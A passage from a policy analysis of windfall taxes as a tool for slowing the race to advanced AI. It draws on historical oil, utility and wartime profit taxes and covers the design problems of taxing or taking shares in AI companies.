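| Deployment: prize at which rivals deploy | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |

A tax changes a company's choice only if it shrinks the prize relative to something the company weighs against it. In the contest model, the company weighs the prize against the money it spends, and in the deployment model, against its investment. A tax that halves the prize doesn't reduce these costs unless the state refunds part of them. In the safety model, moving faster costs no money but lowers the chance that the prize survives, so the tax leaves the company's choice unchanged.

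A payment to the loser works in all three models because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. A tax without deductions might lead a company to order fewer chips, since it hasn't yet paid for them. The tax would have less effect on the decision to release a finished system, when the company has already spent most of the money, and perhaps none on the decision to cut short a safety test.

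## What past windfall taxes raised and how firms responded

Governments have charged windfall taxes for more than a century, first on most kinds of companies in wartime and more recently on energy companies. The results support one conclusion from the race models, that a company's response depends less on the headline rate than on which costs it can deduct and how long it expects the tax to last.

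### Wartime taxes and two meanings of "excess"

Early in the First World War, 22 countries adopted taxes on excess profits, according to *Excess Profit Taxes*, a review for the International Monetary Fund (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022). Denmark's 1915 tax had a top rate of 20% and became known as the goulash tax, after the exporters who were selling food to Germany. Britain was charging 80% by 1918, and the top American rate reached 95% in the Second World War.

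Legislators used two methods to separate ordinary profit from excess profit. One compared a company's profit with its prewar average. The other allowed every company a fixed return on its capital, usually between 5% and 10%, and counted the rest as excess. The following example, with invented figures, shows how much the choice matters.

| Millions | Large steelworks | Small munitions factory |
|---|---|---|
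| Capital | 1,000 | 200 |
| Average profit before the war | 150 | 10 |
| Profit now | 200 | 60 |
| 50% tax on profit above the pre-war average | 25 | 25 |
| 50% tax on profit above 8% of capital | 60 | 22 |

Both companies earn 50 million more than before the war, so they owe the same under the past-average method. The return-on-capital method more than doubles the steelworks' bill, because its profits were already high in peacetime. A government that wants to tax only the gains from a war should use the past average, and one that wants to tax economic rent from any source should use the return on capital.

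Some governments used both methods. British companies could choose whichever method exempted more of their profit. The American law of 1918 made companies pay the larger of the two resulting taxes, but from 1940 they could pay the smaller.

The methods also give companies different incentives to invest. Under the return-on-capital method, a company that invests another 100 million exempts another 8 million of profit each year. Under the past-average method, investing more does not raise the exemption, so this method is better suited to slowing a race. But it would favor a company with large past profits, such as Google, over a laboratory that has never made a profit.

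The wartime taxes provided 32% of British government revenue in 1918 and about 22% of American federal revenue in 1943. British companies still became more profitable. Their average return on equity rose from 10.1% in 1910–1914 to 25.8% in 1915–1918 before tax, and from 9.8% to 14.8% after tax. Shareholders therefore kept about a third of the increase.

The taxes' effect on investment is hard to separate from the war's, since governments were ordering weapons, rationing materials and paying for many of the factories. High rates clearly weakened the incentive to control costs, because at a rate of 95%, another dollar of deductible spending cost a company only about 5 cents. The United States also let companies deduct the cost of new defence plants over five years, which made building them cheaper while the high rates lasted.

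### The American oil tax of 1980

The United States introduced its largest peacetime windfall tax in April 1980. The government was lifting price controls that had kept most American oil far below the world price, and Congress expected oil companies to gain more than $400 billion in profit over the next decade. Congress agreed to end the controls in return for a tax on those gains, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*.

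The crude oil windfall profit tax was based on prices, not profits. For each barrel, a company paid a percentage of the difference between the selling price and a base price that rose with inflation. Large companies paid 70% on oil from old fields, so if a barrel sold for $32 and its base price was $13, the tax was about $13. The rate on newly discovered oil was lower, starting at 30% and later falling to 22.5%, because Congress thought companies needed the higher price to motivate them to look for new oil but not to keep pumping old oil.

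Congress's forecasters expected the tax to raise $393 billion by 1990, but it raised $80 billion. Companies could deduct it from their taxable income, so the government's net gain was only about $38 billion, against a forecast of $223 billion. The forecasters had assumed oil prices would keep rising, but by 1986 prices had fallen below the base prices. In 1987 the tax raised $15 million instead of the predicted $52.5 billion. About a million people and organisations owned a share in an oil well, and many still had to do the paperwork. Congress repealed the tax in 1988.

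The Congressional Research Service estimates that the tax reduced American oil production by between 1.2% and 4.8% from 1980 to 1986. The range is wide because it depends on assumptions about how strongly producers respond to price. Rao (2018), in *Taxes and US Oil Production*, measured that response using monthly records from California's wells. The tax rate varied with a well's age, its output and the type of oil, so Rao could compare wells taxed at different rates in the same month.

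When the after-tax price fell by 10%, production fell by 3% to 3.7%. Applying that response to the Congressional Research Service's figures implies a loss of about 2% of national production. Owners mostly slowed production from their wells and closed very few. A temporary tax gives them a reason to leave oil in the ground until the tax ends, so Rao considers the estimates an upper limit on the response to a permanent tax.

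These estimates, however, cover only production from existing wells. Rao's working paper explains that the method cannot measure exploration. Pumping oil from a finished well resembles selling access to a finished AI model, because the company has already paid most of the cost. Racing to build the next model is more like exploration, in which a company spends heavily before it knows whether it will find anything. The tax may have affected decisions to explore more than it affected production. The Department of Energy's *The Windfall Profit Tax* concluded that the tax deterred investment and recommended repeal, but President Reagan had campaigned on repealing it, so his administration was not a neutral judge.

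American politicians are considering the same kind of tax again. According to an article from Georgia Tech, a bill from Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Ro Khanna would take half of any increase in the oil price above its 2025 average of $69 a barrel. At July's average price of $84, a company would owe $7.50 a barrel even if it was losing money.

### Taxes on profits already made

In July 1997, Britain's Labour government introduced a simpler windfall tax on water, electricity and other utilities that it believed its predecessors had sold too cheaply. Each company owed 23% of the difference between its value and the price investors had paid. The government set that value at nine times the company's average annual profit in the first four years after the sale. A company sold for £1 billion that then made an average of £200 million a year would have been valued at £1.8 billion,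 so it would have owed 23% of £800 million, or £184 million.

The tax raised about £5.2 billion in two instalments, almost exactly as planned. The revenue was easy to forecast because the profits were already in the accounts. For the same reason, no company could reduce its bill by investing less, so the tax was unlikely to affect investment unless companies feared another one. A surprise tax on past profits is therefore close to ideal for raising revenue, but it cannot deter the racing that earned those profits.

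The European Union's 2022 energy contribution was also partly retrospective. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, EU governments agreed in October to tax fossil-fuel companies on their profits for 2022, 2023 or both. The tax was at least 33% of any profit above 120% of a company's average for 2018 to 2021. A company that had averaged €100 million and then made €200 million would owe at least €26.4 million.

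The European Commission expected the contribution to raise about €25 billion, and countries could use equivalent taxes of their own instead. Companies that paid it on their 2022 profits had made most of those profits before the rules existed, so the contribution could affect their later investment only by changing their expectations of future taxes. ExxonMobil challenged it in court in December 2022 and warned that it would discourage investment in Europe.

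### Britain's levy on North Sea profits

Britain introduced the Energy Profits Levy, a tax on oil and gas profits, in May 2022. It has no exemption for a normal return or for profits at past levels. The first rate was 25%, on top of the 40% producers already paid, and the government said the levy would end by December 2025.

It did not keep to this. Full Fact's *The Conservatives* (2026) traces the changes. In November 2022 a Conservative government raised the rate to 35% from January 2023 and extended the levy to March 2028. In March 2024 it announced a further one-year extension, but lost an election before passing it into law. The new Labour government then raised the rate to 38%, bringing the total tax rate to 78%, and extended the levy to March 2030.

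Companies could originally deduct new investment immediately and then deduct a further 80% of it from the profits on which they paid the levy. Together with other tax reliefs, this saved a company with enough profits about £91 in tax for every £100 it invested.

Hebous and colleagues warn that temporary windfall taxes can encourage wasteful investment, which they call gold-plating. Suppose a company normally pays 25% tax on its profits, and a windfall tax raises the rate to 75% for a few years. If it spends £100 million on equipment and deducts this immediately, it saves £75 million in tax, so the equipment costs it £25 million. If the equipment brings in £50 million after the windfall tax ends, the company pays 25% of that in tax and keeps £37.5 million. It makes £12.5 million after tax, even though the equipment brought in only half its purchase price. A new company with no profits cannot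 do this, because it has no tax bill to reduce.

The British levy should therefore have encouraged established producers to invest. But the government cut the extra deduction for most investment in 2023 and abolished it in 2024. Companies also learned from the changes that a promised end date might not hold, and gold-plating is profitable only if the tax rate later falls.

The revenue has disappointed too. At the start, the government expected about £5 billion from the levy in its first year, and after the first increase official forecasters expected about £40 billion over six years. In November 2025 the official forecast for all taxes on British oil and gas production, including the levy, was only £2.7 billion for 2025–26, according to the OBR's *Oil and gas revenues*. (The OBR is the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster.)

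People disagree about how much of this decline the levy caused. Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts* (2025) records Harriet Cross, an opposition member of Parliament, telling the House of Commons that forecasters had cut expected oil and gas revenue by £6.2 billion and that taxes and regulation were entirely to blame. Offshore Energy reported the industry lobby group's claim that keeping the levy will prevent £50 billion of investment. Neither figure measures the levy's effect. Energy prices also fell sharply after 2022, the British North Sea is an old oil province, and lawsuits held up its two largest new projects, Jackdaw and Rosebank, for years.

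Harbour Energy's response suggests that companies moved investment elsewhere. In 2022 Harbour, then the largest oil and gas producer in Britain, made a profit of $2.5 billion before tax but only $8 million after tax, mainly because of a charge for the new levy. It then cut jobs in Britain and spent about $11 billion on oil and gas businesses abroad. However, much of what it bought was in Norway, where the tax rate is also 78%.

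As of October 2026, the British levy was still due to run until March 2030. Deloitte's *Upstream oil and gas taxation* explains that it would end sooner only if oil and gas prices both fell below set thresholds. That looked unlikely after war in the Middle East had pushed fossil-fuel prices up by 83% in a year. The levy's permanent successor would take 35% of revenue above $90 a barrel for oil or 90p a therm for gas, according to AGCC's *Government publishes full details of post EPL North Sea tax regime*. Like the American tax of 1980, the new tax would be based on price, regardless of a company's costs.

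Official forecasters nonetheless expect more drilling. Their October forecast includes revenue from more than a billion barrels in fields companies have not yet developed, according to *Healey's Budget prices in wave of fresh North Sea drilling* (Lyon, 2026). The government may not approve all of those fields, but the forecasters assume that companies would want to develop them.

### Norway's 78% tax

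At least 32 countries have special taxes on high profits from oil, gas or mining. Norway's is the best test of the theory that a tax can take most of a company's profit without discouraging investment, because the rate is very high and the state bears almost the same share of the costs.

Norwegian oil companies pay the ordinary 22% corporate tax and a special tax that adds 56 percentage points. The total has been 78% since 1992. Profitable companies have long been able to deduct the cost of unsuccessful wells, but newcomers had no profits to deduct it from. In 2005 Norway began to pay newcomers the tax value of their exploration losses in cash each year. A company that spent 100 million kroner on a dry well got 78 million back and lost 22 million.

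Exploration then grew from about a dozen wells started in 2005 to around 65 in 2009. In 2010 Lundin, one of the newer companies, made the discovery that led to Johan Sverdrup, one of the largest oil fields ever found in Norwegian waters. The refund was one reason for the increase, along with higher oil prices and the government's offer of more areas to explore. Still, the increase shows that exploration can boom at a 78% tax rate if the state shares the losses.

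In 2022 Norway changed the special tax so that companies could deduct investments immediately and receive a refund for the tax value of their losses. This is close to the cash-flow tax that public finance economists recommend. Total investment reached a record of roughly 250 billion kroner in 2024, before adjusting for inflation.

Part of that record came from an earlier tax break. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, Norway offered companies faster and larger deductions on projects if they submitted the plans by the end of 2022. They rushed to meet the deadline, although the tax rate had not changed. The contest model predicts this strong response to a change in how the tax treats costs.

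Norway and Britain offer the closest thing to an experiment in this history, though their oil fields differ in age and size. Both now tax oil profits at 78%. Norway has kept its rate steady for more than thirty years and pays its share of companies' losses in cash. Britain raised its rate twice in about two years, and a company without profits can only deduct its losses later. Norway's tax is clearly better for a country that wants both revenue and investment. A government trying to slow the AI race would do better with a tax closer to Britain's, without deductions for established companies but with a stable rate.

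### Taxes and innovation

AI companies have to invent what they sell, unlike oil companies, which search for something that already exists. The best long-run evidence on how taxes affect invention comes from *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (2022), in which Ufuk Akcigit, John Grigsby, Tom Nicholas and Stefanie Stantcheva linked American patents since 1920 to changes in state and federal taxes.

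One study found that taxes reduced innovation. When the share of income that inventors kept after personal income tax fell by 1%, they produced about 0.8% fewer patents, and their patents received about 1% fewer citations in total. When a state raised its corporate tax rate by one percentage point, it had about 6% fewer patents, though their average quality did not fall.

Some of the lost innovation moved to other states. When the share of income that inventors could keep in a state rose by 1%, the number of inventors from elsewhere living there rose by about 1.2%, while the number from the state itself rose by only about 0.1%. The 6% figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a national tax. If it applied to a tax of 50 percentage points, it would imply the loss of about 95% of patents.

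These taxes also applied to ordinary income, whereas a windfall tax on AI would apply only to extreme profits. Still, the evidence strongly suggests that inventors and their employers consider how much they will keep if they succeed. This is encouraging for a government that wants to slow AI development, provided the work does not move to another country.

How a tax treats research costs may matter more than its rate on profits. Hebous and colleagues cite studies that found that tax credits and faster deductions encourage research more effectively than lower tax rates do. A government could discourage the race toward advanced AI by withdrawing deductions for spending on it.

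### From oil fields to AI laboratories

Hebous and colleagues define windfall profits as gains that a company did not expect when it invested. An oil company that drilled wells in 2015 did not expect a war in 2022, so taxing its profits from that war could not change its decision to drill. Extreme AI profits would be different because investors are already investing in expectation of them, so a credible tax could reduce spending long before it raised any money.

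Revenue from a windfall tax on AI would be very hard to forecast. In 1980, forecasters overestimated the revenue from the US windfall tax on crude oil fivefold because they misjudged the price of oil. Competition has already forced AI companies to cut prices, and nobody knows what their services will cost in 2035. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a government that plans to use the tax to pay displaced workers. It matters less if the goal is to slow a race, because falling prices would also reduce the profits that companies are racing for.

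AI profits are also easier to move than oil profits. The companies that paid the wartime taxes mostly owned factories, whose value a tax inspector could estimate. An AI company's profits depend heavily on software, patents and other intangible assets, which Hebous and colleagues describe as mobile and hard to value. The company could assign these assets to a subsidiary in a low-tax country while its researchers stayed where they were, which would reduce its tax bill without slowing the research. Hebous and colleagues suggest taxing a company's worldwide profits according to where its customers are, ideally by international agreement.

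Existing tax law is a bad starting point for a tax meant to slow the race. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. One important break for AI spending lets companies deduct the cost of equipment long before it wears out. If Congress based a temporary windfall tax on the same definition of profit, those companies could cut their tax bills by buying more chips before the tax expired, which would speed up the race.

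A permanent tax without those deductions would avoid this, but companies would have to believe it would last. Congress repealed its oil tax after eight years, and Britain changed its levy almost every year. To influence what a laboratory spends in 2027, a tax would have to look certain to survive until the 2030s, when the company that owed it might be the most powerful in the country. Norway has kept its 78% rate for that long, but its industry cooperates and gets most of its costs back.

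## Defining, measuring and timing a tax on AI profits

Most lawmakers who want to tax AI have chosen something easier to measure than profit. Ramzanali's October 2026 list of 34 ways to tax AI includes a windfall profits tax (number 23) among the taxes on "AI companies and enterprise users" (developers and the businesses that buy from them). Ramzanali does not recommend any option in the list over the others.

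Casar's bill would tax tokens or revenue at a rate linked to unemployment, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Sanders would take shares from any company with AI revenue of at least $200 million a year, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* that he calls this a tax "not on the profits" of the largest AI companies. Wyden would tax the gross receipts of data centres.

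Senator Mark Kelly has come closer to proposing a tax on profits. He wants the industry to pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers. The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group that generally favors lower taxes, notes that his plan mentions profits or revenues as possible tax bases. But the plan sets no rate or mechanism. Kelly would say only that a tax was possible, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called for a Europe-wide tax on AI in 2024 but admitted that he was unsure how to design one.

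Economists favor taxing profits more than lawmakers do, though many would not single out AI. The International Monetary Fund advised governments against taxing AI investment and suggested taxes on excess profits, according to the Irish Examiner's *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF*. Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, argue that taxes aimed at AI are a poor tool and that governments should instead capture economic rents across the digital economy. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank, has designed an excess profits tax for American corporations in general.

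Wyden's plan and a bill from Senator Mark Warner would both stop companies from immediately deducting the full cost of data centre equipment. The Tax Foundation responded in August 2026 by arguing for a tax on profits. Three of its analysts said that the tax code should treat all business investment alike, and that the two plans might drive data centres abroad. In a post that Thomson Reuters quotes, they wrote that "taxing resulting profits" would capture the gains from AI without making the United States less competitive.

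This is a good argument if the aim is revenue, but a tax that doesn't weaken companies' incentive to build data centres in America doesn't weaken their incentive to race either. The argument also depends on the government being able to find the profits. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a tax law professor, told Bloomberg Government that the existing corporate income tax "is not working for taxing large multinational companies".

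### Who would owe the tax

The profits from AI could end up with the companies that make chips, rent out computing capacity, develop models or use them. Chip makers have profited most so far. If developers compete hard on price, their customers could eventually profit most, for example by cutting their wage bills.

A tax on AI profits would slow a race to the extent that it reduces the profits a company can get only by winning. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so taxing its profits would not reduce what each laboratory stands to gain from winning. The tax would also do little to raise chip prices, because the price that maximizes Nvidia's profit before the tax also maximizes it afterwards.

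A tax on developers alone would be easy to escape. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and sells services that use them, so it could report its profit at a stage the law did not tax. A laboratory could also stop selling access to its best model and instead use it to design drugs or trade shares. Its windfall would then look like the profit of a drug company or an investment fund.

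The word "developer" is hard to define. Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen ask in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* whether it should include a company that only adapts somebody else's model, and whether size should be measured by computing power, data or revenue. They expect companies to relabel their systems or make small design changes to stay just outside whatever definition the law adopts.

Faivre and Cen suggest that the law could treat a company's activities as AI if it advertises an AI product. This is clever because companies like to exaggerate how much AI they use. It might work for a small tax, but a company that stood to lose half of a trillion-dollar profit would change its advertising.

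### Separating AI from everything else

Faivre and Cen describe two ways to tax only the AI profits of a company such as Microsoft or Alphabet. The company could report how much of its profit comes from AI, or the law could require it to put its AI business in a separate subsidiary. Either way, somebody has to put a price on what the AI business gets from the rest of the group.

Suppose an AI subsidiary earns $60 billion from customers and spends $20 billion on staff and other costs. It also uses computing capacity that costs the group's cloud division $15 billion to provide. If the division charges only that $15 billion, the subsidiary makes $25 billion and owes $12.5 billion under a 50% tax. If the division charges $35 billion, the subsidiary makes $5 billion and owes $2.5 billion, although the group has earned the same amount.

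Tax authorities would normally ask what an unrelated customer would pay. But Anthropic has paid significantly more for compute at short notice than under long contracts, so a corporate group could defend a wide range of prices. Other shared assets have no market price. For example, nobody outside Google can buy the right to put a chatbot at the top of its search page.

Taxing the whole group's profit above a threshold would avoid this argument but start another over where to set the threshold. Alphabet already earns about $159 billion a year before tax, mostly from advertising. If the threshold were $100 billion, it would owe windfall tax on about $59 billion that has little to do with winning the race, and each dollar it lost on AI would reduce that tax by 50 cents. Raising the threshold to $200 billion would exempt Alphabet's current profit, but it would also let a laboratory with no other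 business earn $200 billion a year from winning without owing any windfall tax.

A better threshold would be each company's own recent profit. If Alphabet and a laboratory that had only broken even each gained $200 billion a year from AI, each would owe $100 billion. Before those gains arrived, spending on the race would not reduce Alphabet's windfall tax unless growth in its other businesses had already pushed its profit over the threshold. Alphabet would still have an advantage if AI replaced search. If it lost $100 billion of advertising profit and gained $200 billion from AI, it would owe tax on only half of the gain.

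### What counts as excess

The standard advice in public finance, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) summarise it, is to tax only economic rent. The two wartime methods of doing this, which used past profits or a percentage of capital, work badly for a young AI company.

Anthropic and OpenAI have never had a normal year of profits to use as a baseline. If excess profits were measured against past profits, every dollar of their future profits would be taxed as excess, including a normal return on the money that Anthropic has raised.

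The percentage-of-capital method fails because a laboratory's most valuable assets are its staff's know-how and its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Accountants usually record research as an expense in the year it happens, so a model that cost billions to train may hardly appear among the laboratory's recorded assets. A laboratory that rents its compute may have few other assets to count.

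The next table applies four definitions to a hypothetical developer with $200 billion in revenue, $100 billion in profit, $20 billion of equipment and no profits in earlier years. The fourth column describes the cheapest way to enlarge the exemption.

| Profit that the law exempts | Amount exempt | Tax at 50% | How a company could exempt more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past profits | $0 | $50 billion | Merge with an old, profitable company |
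| 8% of capital in the accounts | $1.6 billion | $49.2 billion | Buy equipment, or put a high value on its models |
| 10% of revenue | $20 billion | $40 billion | Add sales that make little profit |
| A fixed $50 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion | Split into several companies |

Hebous and colleagues warn that companies can shrink their excess profit by inflating the value of their assets. If the developer sold its model weights to an affiliate for $500 billion, and the law allowed that price, the affiliate could exempt another $40 billion of profit a year.

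Counting only physical assets would prevent this. The United States did so in a 2017 tax on companies' foreign income, which exempted income equal to 10% of the value of certain tangible assets. But in an AI race, such a rule would reward companies for buying chips. At a 50% tax rate, buying another $100 billion of chips would exempt $10 billion of profit and save $5 billion in tax each year.

The revenue method has also been used, at least in draft rules. In 2021, 137 countries agreed to treat profit above 10% of revenue as the excess when dividing up taxes on the largest multinationals. Revenue is harder to fake than the value of an algorithm. But the developer in the table could resell $300 billion of chips at cost, which would add nothing to its profit and exempt another $30 billion of that profit from the tax.

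A fixed exemption is still the best of the four for slowing a race. Lawmakers could combine it with the threshold for conglomerates by exempting each company's recent profit plus the same fixed amount. They would have to count all companies under common control as one. Even then, the developer could split its business in two and give its shareholders separate shares in each half. Each half would earn $50 billion and owe nothing.

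### Losses before the windfall

Suppose a developer loses $20 billion a year for three years, earns $100 billion in the fourth and then closes. If the tax rate is 50%, with no exemption, and the developer can't deduct its earlier losses, it owes $50 billion. That is more than its total profit over the four years, which is only $40 billion.

If the law lets the company carry its losses forward, it can subtract the $60 billion of losses from the $100 billion and owes $20 billion. That is half of its total profit, but still too much for the tax to be neutral, because investors could have earned a return elsewhere on the money lost in earlier years. At 8% a year, the three losses are worth $70.1 billion by the fourth year. Hebous and colleagues explain that a government can correct for this by adding interest to the losses or by refunding their tax value as they occur.

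They treat these two corrections as equivalent, which is true for a company that is certain to succeed, but an AI laboratory may fail. The last column of the table shows how likely the $100 billion must be for investors to break even if they commit to all three years of losses at the start and, if the developer fails, receive nothing except any refund.

| 50% tax | Net tax paid if it succeeds | Gain at year-four values if it succeeds | Chance of success that investors need |
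|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $0 | $29.9 billion | 70% |
| Losses not carried forward | $50 billion | –$20.1 billion | More than 100% |
| Losses carried forward | $20 billion | $9.9 billion | 88% |
| Losses carried forward with 8% interest | $14.9 billion | $14.9 billion | 82% |
| Half of each loss refunded at once | $20 billion | $14.9 billion | 70% |

The version without carry-forward discourages the race most, since in this example nobody would fund the developer under it. With the refund, investors need the same 70% as with no tax.

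The difference is smaller if high profits last. A developer that earned $100 billion a year for ten years would owe $500 billion without the carry-forward and $470 billion with it. But the carry-forward would still affect the developer's choices during the race, because each extra dollar it lost would save it 50 cents in tax if it won.

A company can also avoid an excess profits tax by merging with a loss-making company, as Hebous and colleagues note. In an AI race, a failed laboratory's $60 billion of unused losses could save the winner $30 billion in tax, so the winner might pay the laboratory's investors a large part of that to take it over. Investors in every laboratory would then know that they could recover some of their money after losing, at the treasury's expense, even though Congress had never approved a loss refund.

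Abolishing the carry-forward would give the developer a reason to delay its costs until it had a profit to deduct them from. If it could record the $60 billion it spent on training as an asset and write it off in the fourth year, its tax bill would fall back to $20 billion. The law would therefore have to specify the year in which a company can deduct the cost of training a model.

### Delaying or hiding the profit

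A successful developer could postpone the tax for years by reinvesting. If it earned $100 billion, spent it all on data centre equipment and deducted the full cost immediately, it would have no taxable profit. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would deduct $20 billion in the first year and, at a 50% tax rate, owe $40 billion on the remaining $80 billion.

Michel explains in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that immediate deductions bring tax savings forward and push the tax into the future. He considers this equal treatment, not a subsidy, because companies also deduct wages in the year they pay them. He is right that the tax is only delayed, but a company that grows every year can keep delaying it, and an AI company would do so by buying the equipment for the next stage of the race.

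The owners would benefit immediately because reinvested profits raise the share price, and in the United States shareholders generally owe no tax on that gain until they sell. Analysts at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy want Congress to tax such gains as they build up or when owners leave the shares to their heirs, according to Thomson Reuters.

Paying staff in shares also lowers taxable profit. American companies can generally deduct shares given to employees at their market value when the employees receive them. Suppose a laboratory promises shares worth $5 billion, and winning the race raises their value to $50 billion by the time it hands them over. It can deduct $50 billion, which saves it $25 billion in windfall tax at a rate of 50%. The employees owe income tax on the shares, but they still keep a large part of the prize. A tax meant to shrink the prize should limit the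 deduction to the original $5 billion.

Multinational companies can also move profit between countries, partly because it is hard to say where an AI model's work takes place. Kasy (2025) warns in *Taxation and AI* that companies can set fictitious prices for data and algorithms to move profits to countries with the lowest tax rates. For example, a developer that makes $100 billion in the United States might pay a foreign subsidiary $80 billion for the right to use its own model, and report only $20 billion at home.

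The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* cites estimates that profit shifting of all kinds costs governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year. The trust, a non-profit that studies how to share the gains from AI, proposes charging the most profitable companies higher rates worldwide. A company earning $100 billion might pay 30% or more and a small business 20%.

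Hebous and colleagues propose preventing profit shifting by taxing a company's worldwide excess profits according to where its customers are, since payments between the company's subsidiaries cancel out in its worldwide accounts. They estimate that a 10% tax of this kind, adopted everywhere, would raise worldwide corporate tax revenue by about 16%.

If only one country adopted the tax, it would have little effect on the race. A country with 40% of a developer's customers could tax only 40% of the developer's excess profit, so a 50% rate would take a fifth of the total. Taking half would require a rate of 125%. Hebous and colleagues also think that a country acting alone would probably breach its existing tax treaties.

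The 2021 agreement was a step toward a common system. One part would let countries tax a quarter of the largest companies' excess profits according to where their customers are, and another sets a minimum tax rate of 15%. The Windfall Trust proposes gradually raising that share to as much as half and the minimum rate to perhaps 25%. But American objections have stalled the first part, and the second is going ahead but does not apply to American multinationals, which include most of the leading AI companies that a windfall tax would need to reach.

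### Surprise, warning and start dates

Politicians may wait until AI companies are rich before taxing them. Andrew Lautz, then at the Bipartisan Policy Center, told Roll Call in June 2026 that strong profits "could be another signal for policymakers to get involved". Like Britain's 1997 tax on utilities, a tax imposed at that point would be well timed to raise revenue but too late to deter the spending that earned the profits.

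A tax can slow the race only if investors expect it. An investor who thinks there is a 40% chance of a 50% tax should expect to lose a fifth of the profits, even if no bill exists. But if companies think that visible profits will lead Congress to tax them, they have a reason to keep their profits low, and the easiest way to do that is to spend more on the race.

Governments often announce a tax some years before it starts so that companies can prepare. In a race, this could be a serious mistake. Suppose the winner will earn $100 billion a year for ten years, and a 50% tax on profits starts in January 2031.

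| The winner starts earning in | No tax | 50% tax already in force | 50% tax from January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | $1,000 billion | $500 billion | $600 billion |
| January 2031 | $1,000 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion |

With the start date, winning two years sooner is worth an extra $100 billion, before counting interest. A laboratory that was ready to release its system in 2029 would pay $25 billion more in tax if it spent another six months on safety tests. The tax still makes winning the race less profitable, so companies might spend less overall, but the start date would give them a new reason to hurry. They could also sell ten-year licences in December 2030 and collect the money before the tax began.

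Lawmakers can avoid the problem by making the tax take effect the day they announce it, with an exemption so high that no company owes anything yet. The Windfall Clause has such an exemption, and a laboratory that signed it could not escape its terms by finishing early.

### Whether the rate would last

A later Congress can repeal any US law, and taxes are especially vulnerable. The Senate can pass a tax with a simple majority through a special budget procedure, while most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen count this as an advantage, but a later majority could use the same procedure to repeal the tax.

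Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, when Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government's best plan today may not be the one it wants to follow later. The usual example is a government that promises low taxes to attract factories and raises them once the factories are built. To slow a race, a government would instead have to promise a high future tax, and it could later have reasons to set the tax lower or higher than it promised.

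A government might raise the rate once the race is over, because taxing the winner more heavily can no longer discourage the spending that went into the race, and the government may urgently need money for people who have lost their jobs. Investors who expect this should invest less, so a government's inability to promise low taxes would help slow the race.

The winner's power, however, would make it harder to tax. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies have the money and the motive to lobby for narrow definitions and generous exemptions, while the people who would benefit from the revenue are scattered. They cite evidence that companies that lobby more tend to pay lower tax rates. A government might also decide that it was too risky to weaken a company its economy and army had come to depend on.

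The contest model gives a rough idea of how much these doubts matter. With a prize of 100 and no tax, two rivals each spend 25. A 50% tax without deductions cuts that to 12.5 each if both are sure the tax will last. If they see only a 40% chance that it will last, and otherwise expect no tax, they each spend 20. If they expect the government to take 70% in the end, they each spend 7.5.

A treaty would make the rate harder to change, because other governments would expect their share of the revenue. A government could also ask for a binding contract while the companies still need something from it, such as permits for data centres or access to public land. In either case, the government would still have to collect an enormous sum from a company that had already won the race to advanced AI.

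## Taking shares in AI companies instead of taxing profits

A government that takes shares in AI companies now doesn't have to collect an enormous tax from the winner later. It also avoids most of the difficulty of measuring profit, because investors have already priced the shares and a stake in the parent company covers the whole group's profits, whichever subsidiary or country they appear in.

The leading laboratories have little to tax yet besides their shares. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of about $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. It still had operating losses in 2026, but half of its shares would have been worth about $875 billion at the end of its first day of trading in November. But the share price would fall if the government tried to sell much of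 its stake quickly.

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023. Because the threshold depends on sales, the act would not cover a laboratory that sold nothing while it built a far more powerful system.

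Each company would have to give the Treasury enough new shares for the state to own half the company. As the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them all to the Treasury. The state would receive half of every class of shares, including any that give founders extra votes. If a company issued too few, the amount it owed would rise until the state held 60%.

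A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the state would take half of the AI business only. The separation would be extremely hard for a company like Google. Axios compares it to separating online from offline business in 1998.

The shares would go into a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or about $350 billion. This could give everyone in the country just over $1,000, or Congress could spend the money on health care, education or housing. Most of the fund would be shares in companies other than the two leading laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion at the time, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic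 prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026), so half of both would have been worth about $0.9 trillion.

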